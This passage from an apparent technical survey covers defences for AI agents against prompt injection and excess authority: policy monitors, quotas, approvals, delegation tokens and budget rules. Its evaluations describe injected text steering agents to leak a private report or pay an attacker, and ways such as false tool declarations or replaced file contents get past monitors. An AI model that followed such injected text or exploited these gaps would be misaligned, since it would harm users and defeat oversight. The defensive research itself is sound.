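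CaMeL also completes fewer tasks when its policy checks are on. When Garby and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 runs without the checks and 18 with them. *AgentSys* (2026) reports a completion rate of about 30% for CaMeL on AgentDojo with the older GPT-4o-mini.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) objects that such comparisons make the unprotected agent look better than it is. In practice, its users would have to approve each consequential action, whereas an agent with labels needs approval only when a call fails the policy check. The paper therefore counts the tasks that an agent could finish without any approvals. With the model o3-mini, an agent without labels finished 24% and FIDES finished 50%. The paper's own system, Prudentia, which tells the planner about the labels and policies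 so that it can plan around them, finished 59%.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. Endorsement also explains much of the success of Randori, an agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in their language. With its label checks on, Randori completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2. Across three models, the attack succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent's plan endorsed the file, and no label could show that the new instructions were malicious.

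More recent results suggest that the loss of useful work can be small. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that completed 88.0% to 90.0% of the 200 tasks on a benchmark called Bench-Corp, depending on the model, and resisted every attack. Control versions that left the agent open to attack completed 90.0% to 92.5% of the tasks, but 30.0% to 39.5% of the attacks on them succeeded. The evaluation omitted AgentDojo, partly because frontier models now resist its attack templates without any defence. A perfect security score on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence that a defence works when it runs on a current model.

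### Rules about a whole task

CaMeL evaluates its policies one call at a time, which makes some rules hard to express. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a security team requires an agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket before finishing. No single call violates this rule, and halting the agent would only leave the ticket open.

Another way is to check the plan before it runs, which is possible with CaMeL because its plans are programs. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the plan into a finite set of states and use a model checker to test the rule on every path through them. If a path leaves a ticket open, the checker returns that path and the planner can revise the plan. The translation allows a loop to repeat any number of times, so the checker sometimes rejects a safe plan.

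A label can show that a document is public, but a limit on use, such as allowing the agent to send the document only once and to one particular person, needs a different kind of record. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) combines labels with permissions that the agent uses up. Such permissions are examples of consumable authority, as are quotas and one-time approvals.

Their main example is a report that an agent must deliver. The agent has to read a private report, extract the public fields, look up Alice's address and send her the result once. Text that the agent reads along the way may tell it to send the full report, use another address or send the message again. The agent has six tools: Read fetches the report, Sanitize selects its public fields, Lookup finds Alice's directory record, Extract takes the address from that record, Other reads unrelated content, and Send delivers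 the email. Three lines of the policy express the main requirements:

```
origin report_body { via: Send argument: body producer: Sanitize }
resolve target: Lookup() -> destination
message.send(@target) { args: [recipient, body] }
```

The first line is an origin rule, which requires the body of the email to come from Sanitize. Agenra can check this because the agent refers to earlier results through handles, which name stored values that nobody can change. When the agent asks to send a value, the monitor retrieves both the value and the record of the call that produced it, so the agent cannot submit the full report while claiming it is the summary. Identical text from another tool also fails, because the rule concerns which tool produced the text, not its content.

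The second line creates a slot called `target`, which only a successful call to Lookup can fill, so an address in a stranger's email has no effect on it. If a later lookup returns the same address, the slot keeps its value, but if it returns a different one, the slot becomes invalid for the rest of the task. The third line permits the agent to send a message to the address in the slot. The default quota of one applies, so the agent may use this permission once.

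Agenra also labels data. Each label is a triple $(s, C, t)$ of a sensitivity level, a set of categories such as "credentials", and a mark that is true if the source is trusted. When a call uses two values, the combined label has sensitivity $\max(s_1,s_2)$ and categories $C_1 \cup C_2$, and is marked trusted only if both inputs are.

The policy allows only public data to reach the mail server. Sanitize labels its result public, but the original report remains confidential. A message that combined the two would be confidential, so Agenra would block it.

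The original policy had no origin rule, so it would have let the agent send Alice any unrelated public text. Even with the rule, an agent could run Sanitize on text from an attacker and send the result. Shivakumar and colleagues prevented this with a second origin rule, which requires Sanitize's input to come from Read. The monitor could not have inferred either rule from the user's intention.

### Matching and charging

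Every effect of a call needs a permission on two lists, the user's permissions and a separate ceiling that the application sets. If the user allows two messages but the application allows one, Agenra rejects the second. Each permission $p$ consists of an action $\alpha_p$, a set of resources or slots $R_p$, a set of allowed argument names $K_p$, conditions on argument values $\chi_p$, and a quota $m_p$. It matches a call with action $\alpha$, resource $r$ and arguments $x$ when

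$$\alpha = \alpha_p \;\wedge\; r \in G_{B,I}(R_p) \;\wedge\; \text{keys}(x) \subseteq K_p \;\wedge\; \chi_p(x).$$

$B$ holds the current contents of the slots, and $I$ lists the invalid ones. $G_{B,I}$ replaces each slot with its contents, and an empty or invalid slot contributes nothing. So before the lookup, the permission to message `@target` matches no address.

On each list, the monitor chooses the first matching permission that still has quota, a method called first-fit allocation. It reserves one unit of quota for each effect, so an email to two recipients needs two units. If either list cannot cover every effect, the monitor discards all the reservations and blocks the call.

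Otherwise, once the labels, origin rules and other checks also allow the call, the monitor commits it, which means recording the call and spending the reserved quota. Let $\tau$ be the list of calls so far, and let $u_P$ and $u_A$ count how often the agent has used each permission on the user's and the application's lists. If $\sigma$ is the record of the new call, and $q_P$ and $q_A$ are the reserved charges, the commit step makes three updates:

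$$\tau \leftarrow \tau \cdot \sigma, \qquad u_P \leftarrow u_P + q_P, \qquad u_A \leftarrow u_A + q_A.$$

The monitor also stores the output's label and records which earlier results the call used. The slots in $B$ and $I$ stay as they are until a lookup returns a result. For the first email to Alice, both send counters go from zero to one. The tool runs only after the monitor has made these updates.

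If the tool fails, Agenra does not restore the permission that the call used, because a failure report does not prove that nothing happened. For example, the mail server may have accepted the message just before the connection dropped, and restoring the permission would let the agent send it again.

Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization*, the documentation for a Cedar component in a toolkit for building agents, describes a counter that follows the opposite rule and increases only after successful calls. A policy can permit `send_email` while `call_count < 5`. In the case of the dropped connection, the count would not change even though Alice had received the email, so the policy limits confirmed successes rather than emails sent. According to a comment in the example, this condition permits four emails and blocks the fifth. But a count of earlier successes would be only four when the agent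 tried to send the fifth, so the condition would permit it. A developer who needs an exact limit should test this behavior.

If failed calls count against the limit and the email really did fail, Alice receives nothing and the agent has no permission to try again. Restoring permission after a failure makes sense for a quota that rations a service, where an extra attempt does little harm, but it is risky for an action that must happen at most once.

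### Approving one exact call

An application can also require a person to approve an email before it goes out. An approval in Agenra covers one operation with exact arguments, including the identities of the stored values. If the agent edits the summary, the approval no longer applies. It also stops applying if the agent runs Sanitize again and gets an identical summary, because the new result has a new identity. The monitor uses up the approval before the tool runs and does not restore it if the tool fails.

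An approved call must still pass the other checks. Approval to send the full report does not override the rule that only public data may be sent out, and a second approval does not let the agent send more once it has used up its send quota. Shivakumar and colleagues proved that each approval leads to at most one attempt to run the tool within a task. The proof does not cover resets, such as restoring old records that list a used approval as unused.

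A system must also avoid creating two approvals from one decision. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) describes CapLease, which identifies each approval by the action and the user's confirmation. If software requests authorization again for the same action and confirmation, CapLease returns the existing record with its remaining budget. This works only if a retried confirmation prompt keeps its original identifier.

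Shivakumar and colleagues also proved that Agenra allows an email to contain confidential data only if that data has passed through a trusted release step such as Sanitize. Only a trusted release can lower sensitivity, and joining labels never does. An email containing confidential data that has not been through such a step is therefore labelled confidential, and the policy requires the label to be public. Together with the results about origins, slots, quotas and approvals, this means that the agent can attempt at most one approved email, with a body from Sanitize, to the address the directory supplied.

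### How a wider permission can block a task

People revise permissions while agents are using them, and with consumable authority even a more generous rule can break a task that used to work. Suppose an agent may delete object $B$ once and object $A$ once, and the permissions stand in that order. Someone then widens the first permission from $\{B\}$ to $\{A,B\}$. First-fit allocation has these results:

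| Calls | Before: $\{B\}$, then $\{A\}$ | After: $\{A,B\}$, then $\{A\}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $B$, then $A$ | Allowed | Allowed |
| $A$, then $B$ | Allowed | $A$ uses the first permission, and nothing is left for $B$ |
| $A$, then $A$ | Second call blocked | Allowed, using both permissions |

The change blocks a legitimate sequence and allows the agent to delete $A$ twice. Comparing individual requests would show no difference, because both versions permit deleting $A$ and deleting $B$. A test that deletes $B$ and then $A$ would also succeed.

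Shivakumar and colleagues trace this problem to Barth and Mitchell's 2006 work on licences for digital media. In one example, a customer has a licence to play any one of the items $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a dated licence to play $d$. An industry standard required players to use dated licences first. If the seller widens the dated licence to also cover $a$, playing $a$ uses up that licence and the customer can no longer play $d$.

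A better choice of permission would help in some cases, but no method can succeed in all of them without knowing which calls will come later. Suppose there are two permissions, $\{A,B\}$ and $\{A,C\}$, each with a quota of one. The sequence $A$, $B$ is feasible if $A$ uses $\{A,C\}$, and the sequence $A$, $C$ is feasible if $A$ uses $\{A,B\}$. Both sequences begin with $A$, so a deterministic method that sees only the calls made so far must use the same permission for $A$ in both. It therefore fails on one of them: the agent cannot complete $A$, $B$ if the method uses $\{A,B\}$, or $A$, $C$ if it uses $\{A,C\}$.

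The proof assumes that charges are final, so it does not apply to a system that can move an earlier charge to another permission. Such a system would still let the agent delete $A$ twice in the first example unless it also had a separate limit for each object. Agenra keeps first-fit allocation, which at least makes the result predictable from the order of the list, and checks each revision for sequences it would break.

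### Certifying a revision

Let $\text{Adm}(P,A)$ be the set of call sequences, together with the results of the calls, that the monitor allows under a user list $P$ and an application list $A$. A revision to $P'$ and $A'$ preserves existing workflows if

$$\text{Adm}(P,A) \subseteq \text{Adm}(P',A').$$

Testing sequences one by one is not enough, because they can be arbitrarily long when a quota is unlimited, and message texts can vary without limit. Shivakumar and colleagues instead use a simulation, which is a relation between the usage counters of the old list and those of the new one. The relation must hold at the start. Whenever it holds and the old list allows a call, the new list must allow that call too, and the relation must still hold afterwards. By induction, every sequence that the old lists allowed remains possible.

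Raising a quota is an example. Let $r_i$ be what remains of permission $i$ on the old list and $r'_i$ what remains on the new list, and let the relation be $r'_i \ge r_i$ for every $i$. The relation holds at the start. If the old list charges permission $j$, then permission $j$ also has capacity on the new list, so the new list charges some permission $k \le j$.

- If $k = j$, both counts fall by one and the relation still holds.
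- If $k < j$, the old list must have skipped permission $k$ because $r_k = 0$. The new list had capacity there, so $r'_k \ge 0$ after the charge. The charge to $j$ on the old list only lowers $r_j$.

The widened deletion permission has no simulation because, after the agent deletes $A$, the old list still permits deleting $B$ but the new one does not.

Agenra recognizes three kinds of edit from their structure: raising a quota, adding a permission at the end, and swapping neighbouring permissions that never match the same effect. For other edits to lists with finite quotas, Python code proposes a relation between the counters and Lean checks it. A wrong proposal cannot lead to a false certificate, because Lean repeats the comparison with the matching function the running monitor uses. In timing tests, a typical structural check took about a tenth of a second.

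Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 revisions to test the method, including all 24 orderings of a list of four permissions. A separate program explored every sequence and found that 21 revisions preserved all existing workflows and 30 did not. Agenra certified all 21 harmless revisions (16 from their structure and five by simulation) and none of the 30 harmful ones. The proof already rules out false certificates if the surrounding software is correct, so the harmful revisions mainly test that software. It is more informative that Agenra certified all 21 harmless revisions, because the method can miss some. It may still do so elsewhere, and because these 51 revisions were written for the test, they don't show how often real edits would be certified.

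In one real edit, the developers of Dyad, an open-source application builder, raised an agent's free quota from five messages to ten, and Agenra certified the change. With two possible chats for each message, the old quota allows $2^0 + 2^1 + \cdots + 2^5 = 63$ sequences, all of which are among the 2,047 that the new quota allows. The certificate covers only successful messages within one quota period, because Agenra does not model Dyad's refunds for failed messages or its quota resets.

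### Preserving work does not make it safe

The preservation condition covers only what the old policy allowed, so a revision can satisfy it and still add a harmful permission. Shivakumar and colleagues tested this on the deletion example with six workflows that an agent should be able to complete. They treated deleting $A$ twice, deleting $B$ twice and touching a third object $C$ as forbidden.

| Revision | Workflows kept | Certified | Allows something forbidden |
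|---|---|---|---|
| Widen $\{B\}$ to $\{A,B\}$ | 4 of 6 | No | Yes |
| Add a second permission for $A$ | 6 of 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Raise the quota for $B$ | 6 of 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Reverse the two permissions | 6 of 6 | Yes | No |
| Remove the permission for $A$ | 1 of 6 | No | No |

The report task has the same problem. Raising the lookup quota harmlessly lets the agent check Alice's address again. Raising the send quota on both lists also preserves every workflow, but it lets the agent send a second approved email when the user asked for only one.

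Agenra therefore has a separate analysis that searches for forbidden results by exploring every combination of calls and results up to a chosen length, using the same Lean functions as the monitor. For the report task with a send quota of one, it found no violation in sequences of up to eight steps. With a quota of two, it found the second email. Searching six steps took under a second and covered 66,575 states, but searching eight took about two and a half minutes and covered 12.3 million, so the analysis suits only short tasks.

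Tests with live agents provide less evidence of Agenra's advantages. In 20 attacked runs without a guard, the models Qwen and Hermes sent the private report 15 times and once, respectively. Agenra reduced both numbers to zero, but so did a simple guard that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote by hand. Qwen completed the task in only five of the attacked runs and Hermes in ten, with or without a guard. In further tests with Claude models on GitHub tasks, no attack succeeded even without a guard.

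Shivakumar and colleagues also implemented the report task with CaMeL's policy engine, adding their own code to track the recipient, quota and approvals. Both versions gave the right answer in all 384 test cases, so other monitors can enforce the same rules. Agenra's distinctive contribution is writing quotas as declarations, which makes it possible to prove what a revision preserves.

### What Agenra takes on trust

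Cedar's proofs concern a model of the code that customers run, whereas Agenra runs a compiled Lean core, and many of its proofs apply directly to the functions in that core. Its trusted base is still large:

- **The Python layer** translates policies, passes calls to Lean and starts the tools. An error there could run a different call from the one that Lean approved. Agenra also relies on Python to keep the agent away from the monitor's internal objects, and Python does not isolate arbitrary code running in the same process.
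- **Labels and declarations** must be truthful. Sanitize must really remove the private fields, the directory must return Alice's real address, and each tool must have only the effects that the application has declared. In one experiment, a tool that deleted more than its declaration stated got an undeclared deletion past the monitor.
- **Calls** must run one at a time. Agenra uses a lock to ensure that it finishes processing one result before it considers the next call.

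The proofs about revisions also assume that outside services return the same results under the old policy and the new one.

The lock prevents an error that *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* calls stale authorization. Suppose an agent has $500 left in its budget and requests two refunds of $450 at the same time. If the monitor checks both requests before it records either payment, each appears to fit the budget, and the shop pays out $900.

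## Passing authority from one agent to another

Agents can also delegate work to other agents. An assistant preparing an expense summary might ask a second agent to review it, and the reviewer might start a third to check the figures. Tool calls then come from agents the user has never dealt with. Surapani and colleagues note that information gets lost along such a delegation chain. Each agent may pass on only part of the task, and the last one may call a tool with a credential that identifies its software but not the user. Authority often passes down the chain without being narrowed, so an agent asked only to summarize documents may inherit permission to change them.

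### Comparing two grants

The remedy is attenuation, which needs an exact definition of "narrower". Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, define it as an order on grants. A grant $\gamma$ has four main parts. $C$ is the set of effects the holder may cause, and $O$ is a set of obligations, such as getting a manager's approval first. $X$ is a set of constraints on which sources may fill in details, and $\Delta$ holds validity conditions such as an expiry time. A grant $\gamma'$ attenuates $\gamma$, written $\gamma' \le \gamma$, when

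$$C' \subseteq C, \qquad O \subseteq O', \qquad X \subseteq X', \qquad \Delta' \Rightarrow \Delta.$$

The new holder may do no more than the old one and must meet at least the same obligations and constraints. Its grant is valid only while the conditions on the old holder's grant hold. In Wei and Xiong's example, an assistant may send an expense summary to the user's manager, Alice, within 24 hours and after approval. The assistant gives the reviewing agent permission to read the summary but not to send it.

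Now take a chain $\gamma_0, \gamma_1, \ldots, \gamma_n$ in which each grant attenuates the one before. The claim is that every $\gamma_i \le \gamma_0$. It holds for $\gamma_0$, since every set is a subset of itself. If it holds for $\gamma_i$, then

$$C_{i+1} \subseteq C_i \subseteq C_0, \qquad O_0 \subseteq O_i \subseteq O_{i+1}, \qquad \Delta_{i+1} \Rightarrow \Delta_i \Rightarrow \Delta_0,$$

and $X$ behaves like $O$, so it holds for $\gamma_{i+1}$ too. By induction, no chain can exceed its root grant, however long it is. A monitor that permits only effects in the presented grant therefore permits only effects in $C_0$.

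The proof is easy because its premises do most of the work:

- **A monitor verifies every hop.** Otherwise an agent could simply write itself a wider grant.
- **The comparison of scopes is correct.** Wei and Xiong describe how "send this summary to Alice" can turn into a credential for sending mail, which a mail service then checks only for validity. Every check succeeds, but the restriction to Alice has disappeared.
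- **No other credential is available.** If the reviewer can find a mail password on its machine, it can send the summary without presenting its grant. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 measurement of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, of which 40.55% offered tools with no authentication at all. A narrow token does not restrict access to a server that never asks for one.

Comparing scopes is harder when agents create new things. *L3M* (2026) describes a system in which agents start other agents to develop software. Each child agent gets access to its parent's own refs, which are named pointers to versions of the code. The parent's stored grant does not list these refs, so descendants can have access outside the root's stored grant. The designers had to extend the limit on descendants' access to include these refs.

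The theorem also does not rule out one agent in the chain influencing another. The reviewer cannot send the summary, but its comments might lead the assistant to send it. The root grant still limits what the assistant can do, but the reviewer's narrower grant does not.

### Tokens that carry their own limits

A monitor can learn about the chain from the token that an agent presents. Birgisson and colleagues designed an influential token of this kind, described in Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), *Macaroons*. It uses HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code that nobody can compute without the key. Suppose a storage service has a secret key $K$ and issues a token with a random identifier $n$. Two holders in turn add restrictions, called caveats:

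$$s_0 = \text{HMAC}(K, n)$$

$$s_1 = \text{HMAC}(s_0, \text{"chunks 100 to 500"})$$

$$s_2 = \text{HMAC}(s_1, \text{"read only"})$$

The first holder passes on $n$, the caveat and $s_1$, but keeps $s_0$. The recipient can use $s_1$ to add another caveat, but removing the first would require $s_0$, which nobody can work out from $s_1$. The service starts from $K$, recomputes the codes and checks the last one, then tests every caveat against the request. All must hold, so an extra caveat can only rule requests out. Nobody writes a new scope, so there is no need to compare two scopes. A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service, for example that the user is still logged in.

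Only a service that knows $K$ can verify a macaroon. Prakash (2026) objects in *AIP* that sharing the key with more services would let each of them forge tokens. AIP, a protocol for agents, uses public-key signatures instead, so a service can check a token without being able to create one. Whoever starts the task signs a block containing the permitted scope, a budget ceiling, a maximum delegation depth and an expiry time. Each delegating agent then appends a signed block with the recipient, the purpose and a scope no wider than the previous block's. A block adds 340 to 380 bytes, and verifying a chain of depth five takes less than a millisecond. Prakash's implementation rejected all 600 attacks in its tests.

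*SentinelAgent* (2026) also requires each token to include a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the previous one, and the chain to begin with a human user. An attacker then cannot move a link from one chain to another unnoticed. The services that receive the tokens must cooperate for these designs to work, and Surapani and colleagues point out that tool servers have not yet adopted them or agreed on a common vocabulary.

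### How AgentCap checks a chain

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) built AgentCap, a more complete system for checking agents' tool calls. Its policy engine issues a signed token for each approved call, and a separate gateway verifies the token before the tool runs. In the banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. A supervisor agent may pass its token to a worker if the policy allows delegation between those types of agent.

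Let $a$ be the action, $r$ the resource, $b$ the call budget, $e$ the expiry time and $d$ the number of further delegations allowed. The worker's token must satisfy

$$a' = a, \quad r' = r, \quad b' \le b, \quad e' \le e, \quad d' < d.$$

The action and resource have to stay the same, so the gateway only needs to compare three numbers. The drawback is that a supervisor cannot narrow access from a folder to one of its files. When the worker presents its token, the gateway works from the leaf of the chain to the root:

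1. It checks the supervisor's signature, which covers every other field of the worker's token.
2. It compares the worker's limits with a copy of the supervisor's limits, saved at the time of delegation.
3. It checks whether anyone has revoked the worker's token.
4. It moves up to the supervisor's token. If that token came from another agent, the gateway repeats the same three checks.
5. At the root, it checks for revocation and verifies the policy engine's signature.

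The gateway also checks that the token has not expired, has budget left, belongs to the agent presenting it and matches the requested call. It rechecks the whole chain on every call, so revoking the supervisor's token also blocks the worker's next call. Verifying a three-level chain took a median of 151.4 microseconds.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another prompt-injection benchmark. The table gives percentages with and without AgentCap.

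| Benchmark and model | Attacks succeeding, without | Attacks succeeding, with | Tasks completed under attack, without | Tasks completed under attack, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63 | 5.09 | 73.61 | 74.88 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23 | 0.00 | 75.68 | 75.04 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24 | 8.63 | 74.10 | 69.92 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95 | 0.00 | 72.96 | 69.92 |

Without attacks, AgentCap reduced task completion by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. Some of the attacks that still succeeded aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. Others used arguments the policy left unprotected or data fields it had not labelled.

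These benchmarks mainly test the policy on individual calls. Delegation was tested much less, in separate scenarios where AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave delegation between separately run organizations to future work.

### Revoking a grant during a task

An AgentCap token covers one kind of action for a short time. Wei and Xiong's grant covers a whole task, and a monitor checks each call against the task's current state, including the remaining budget and the grant's version number. If the user withdraws permission, the version number increases, and monitors refuse new operations under the old version. This prevents every descendant from starting new operations, without anyone having to find its token. Operations already under way must be handled separately.

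The method depends on monitors learning about the new version. A service that verifies a token offline may continue to accept it after the user has revoked it. Birgisson and colleagues list the main remedies: make tokens expire quickly, require recent proof of validity, consult a revocation list, or split authority so that the holder has to keep collecting fresh pieces. All but the first require contacting another service, and short-lived tokens must be renewed often. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a protocol called AITH that sends out revocations within one second, during which an agent may still act on revoked authority.

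AgentCap can also revoke tokens automatically. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and every denied or abnormal call multiplies it by 0.7. After two such calls the score is 0.392 and the agent loses permission to write, and after three it is 0.274 and AgentCap revokes everything. This limits an agent that keeps probing for gaps, but an attacker could disable an honest agent by tricking it into three forbidden calls.

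Wei and Xiong have specified their model but not measured it in use. They cite a technical report on a related system, cA2A, in which attenuation checks on 5,400 generated chains took about 0.22 milliseconds per hop.

### Why subsets do not protect a budget

Permission to read a file does not run out, so a parent can give it to two children without increasing what the group can do. Passing on consumable authority, such as a budget, can increase it. Suppose a parent with a budget of $100 gives each of two children a grant to spend up to $100. Each grant is a subset of the parent's, so both pass the attenuation check, but together the children can spend $200. AgentCap's condition $b' \le b$ has the same limitation, because it compares each child only with its parent and does not account for siblings.

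Preventing this requires a rule about the sum. If the parent has budget $B$, spends $c$ itself and gives its children budgets $b_1, \ldots, b_k$, then

$$c + \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i \le B.$$

A parent agent's own spending, $c$, plus the budgets it gives its children, $b_i$, must not exceed its budget, $B$. For example, a parent with $100 could spend $10 and give its children $50 and $40. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves by induction that this rule keeps the whole tree's spending within the budget of the agent at the top. An agent without children spends at most its own budget. If each child's subtree stays within that child's budget, the parent's subtree spends at most $c + \sum b_i$, which is no more than $B$. Software can check the planned budgets in one pass before any agent runs.

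Most implementations enforce the rule by moving budget instead of copying it. *L3M* treats a child's budget as a loan, rejects loans larger than what the parent has left, and returns the loan when the child finishes. In *Concordat* (2026), a toolkit for building agents, delegation also subtracts the child's allowance from the parent's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $100 that gave a child −$50 would have had $150. The developers fixed this in the next version.

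*Agent Contracts* (2026) returns unspent budget to a shared pool for other agents to use. This reduces waste, but the system has to verify that the budget is unspent.

### Keeping the total through a crash

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, show how a refund can let agents exceed a correctly divided budget. A coordinator is allowed to make two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost. The coordinator assumes that A has failed, takes back its allowance and gives it to B, which makes another payment. A's original payment then goes through, so the agents have made three payments with permission for two.

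A longer timeout does not solve the problem, because a missing reply never proves that nothing happened. Agenra keeps a failed call's permission spent for the same reason, and Zhu and Wang's protocol likewise continues to charge for uncertain payments. It assigns every unit of the budget to one of six categories:

$$\text{Available} + \text{Transit} + \text{Reserved} + \text{Quarantined} + \text{Committed} + \text{Forfeited} = \text{Issued}.$$

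Suppose a worker with $100 wants to make a purchase that costs at most $50. The protocol moves $50 from available to reserved, and then to quarantined before the request leaves. If the worker crashes at this point, its records still show $50 available and $50 quarantined. What happens next depends on the evidence:

- A signed receipt for $45 moves $45 to committed and returns $5 to available.
- Proof that the payment gateway never accepted the request, and can no longer accept it, returns the full $50.
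- If no evidence arrives, the $50 stays in quarantine, or an administrator permanently forfeits it.

Money passing between agents counts as in transit until the recipient accepts it or the sender safely cancels the transfer. When two branches of work merge, an agent may combine their budgets only if no unit of money appears in both, because otherwise it could count the same $50 twice.

The conservation proof treats each unit as a separate object with one location. At the start, every unit is available to the root. Each step moves a unit from one category to another without copying or deleting it, so the total never changes. A further theorem shows, under stronger assumptions, that confirmed external charges plus the maximum cost of uncertain operations never exceed the original budget. Every payment must go through the gateway, the gateway must enforce the maximum charge and recognize repeated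 requests, and its receipts must be complete and truthful. If a provider leaves some costs out of its receipt, the eventual invoice can exceed the budget.

Zhu and Wang checked small versions of the protocol with a model checker. It found no violations in the 16,592 states of a model with two units of budget and two actors, or in the 21 states of a model of splitting and joining budgets. When they changed the protocol to refund money after a timeout, the checker found the resulting error. They built a prototype from two communicating processes and killed processes nine times across ten test schedules. A separate checking program found no violations. The prototype did not transfer budget between databases or join budgets from different branches, so the evidence for those steps comes from the written proofs and the small models.

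The protocol can leave money unused, and some loss of flexibility is unavoidable. If two agents lose contact while one unit of shared budget remains, and each can spend it without asking anyone, both might do so because neither can tell whether the other has. Zhu and Wang use this argument to prove that no protocol can both guarantee agents this independence and keep total spending within the budget. Dividing the budget in advance lets each agent spend its own share while disconnected, but not the other's.

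A central account avoids dividing the budget among agents, but it has to be reachable. *FactGate* (2026) uses one to limit how much data a group of agents can extract. All descendants draw on the root agent's account, so creating more agents adds no capacity. If a parent and child request the same fact, only the first request counts. Revoking the root blocks new queries from all of them, and every delegation needs a person's approval. Wei and Xiong add that a limit on each task does not limit a user's total. Ten tasks with $100 each can spend $1,000 unless another account covers them all.

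### Signed limits or a central policy

Signed tokens can set a limit on an agent's authority that later administrators cannot accidentally widen. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *InterSAGE* that this is their main advantage over policy servers, where one mistaken edit can give an agent more authority. Another organization can also verify a signed limit without access to the policy server. InterSAGE is a proposed architecture, and the paper leaves detailed proofs and performance tests to later papers.

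Central evaluation lets a policy server use information that did not exist when the token was signed. Tallam proposes evaluating the whole delegation chain and the session history. The server can then apply a rule such as Schneider's ban on Send after FileRead, even if the agent's token allows sending. Many existing policy engines have information only about the most recent caller, so they cannot apply rules about the agents before it.

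*Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds delegation to an organization's existing central policy. Its main theorem is that the system allows an agent's request only if a human has the relevant permission, a valid chain connects that human to the agent, and the request falls within a valid scope. Decisions for existing users stay the same. If an employee loses access to a database, the employee's agents lose it at their next check, whereas a signed token might stay valid until it expires or someone revokes it.

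An operator can require both a token and a policy check. If $T$ is the set of calls that the token allows and $P$ the set that the current policy allows, the monitor permits only $T \cap P$. A mistaken edit to $P$ cannot take an agent beyond $T$, and a stricter $P$ takes effect immediately. Whichever checks the operator uses, budgets need shared spending records or exclusive shares for each agent, because a valid signature does not show whether another agent has already spent the money. The drawback of requiring both checks is that an agent that legitimately needs more authority has to get a new token as well as a policy change.

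## Whether tools do only what they declare

A monitor decides whether to allow a tool call before the tool runs, so it relies on a declaration of what the tool will do. Undoing the call later requires the same information. Suppose an agent has a tool called `delete_draft`. A full declaration would name the resource affected (the named draft and nothing else) and the kind of effect (deletion). It would also specify whether anyone can reverse the effect, perhaps by restoring the draft from a trash folder, and whether the call is safe to repeat. Deleting a draft is safe to repeat because the second call has no further effect, unlike sending an email, where a second call delivers another copy.

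### Tool annotations in MCP

MCP lets a tool's author attach four yes-or-no annotations to it. If the author leaves one out, the default is cautious.

| Annotation | Question | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| `destructiveHint` | If it makes changes, can they be destructive and not merely additive? | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat a call with the same arguments? | No |
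| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool interact with outside entities? | Yes |

These annotations are only part of a declaration. They do not name resources, so `delete_draft` and a tool that empties a whole mailbox could have identical annotations. An action can also be irreversible without being "destructive". Sending an email, for example, only adds a message, but the sender cannot take it back. The annotations also apply to a tool as a whole, but a tool with a preview option might be harmless in one call and destructive in the next. The Model Context Protocol project's interest group on annotations is still considering whether to allow values that change between calls.

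All four annotations are hints. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) explain in a blog post that a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the design how a client could use a flag it could not trust. The maintainers answer that hints can help a client decide when to ask the user for confirmation, but guarantees have to come from sandboxes and network controls. Most clients trust any server the user has installed, so a false `idempotentHint` on a payment tool could lead a client to retry after a lost connection and pay twice.

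Inaccurate descriptions are common. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the plain-language descriptions of MCP tools with their code. Of the 17,030 tools that had a description, 1,907 (11.2%) did not match it, and 775 of the 2,214 servers had at least one such tool. One tool was described as providing weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates. In about three-quarters of the cases, the mismatch concerned the tool's main function, often because the code lacked a feature in the description. In the rest, the tool had undeclared side effects, such as changing stored data or sending the user's query to another server.

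The researchers used a language model to compare each tool's code with its description. They asked it once whether the two matched and once whether they did not, and used a third prompt to settle disagreements. They then checked 400 of its verdicts by hand and found that it had wrongly flagged 8 of 200 tools and wrongly passed 5 of another 200. If it was wrong at the same rate about all the tools it passed, it missed roughly 380 more mismatches, so the true total is probably above 1,907.

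### How an undeclared deletion passes a correct monitor

Suppose the policy lets the agent delete draft A and nothing else. The author of `delete_draft` has added a clean-up step that also deletes the draft's previous version, B, but has not updated the declaration. For a call $c$, let $D(c)$ be the declared effects, $E(c)$ the actual effects and $P$ the permitted ones:

$$D(c) = \{\text{delete } A\}, \qquad P = \{\text{delete } A\}, \qquad E(c) = \{\text{delete } A, \text{delete } B\}.$$

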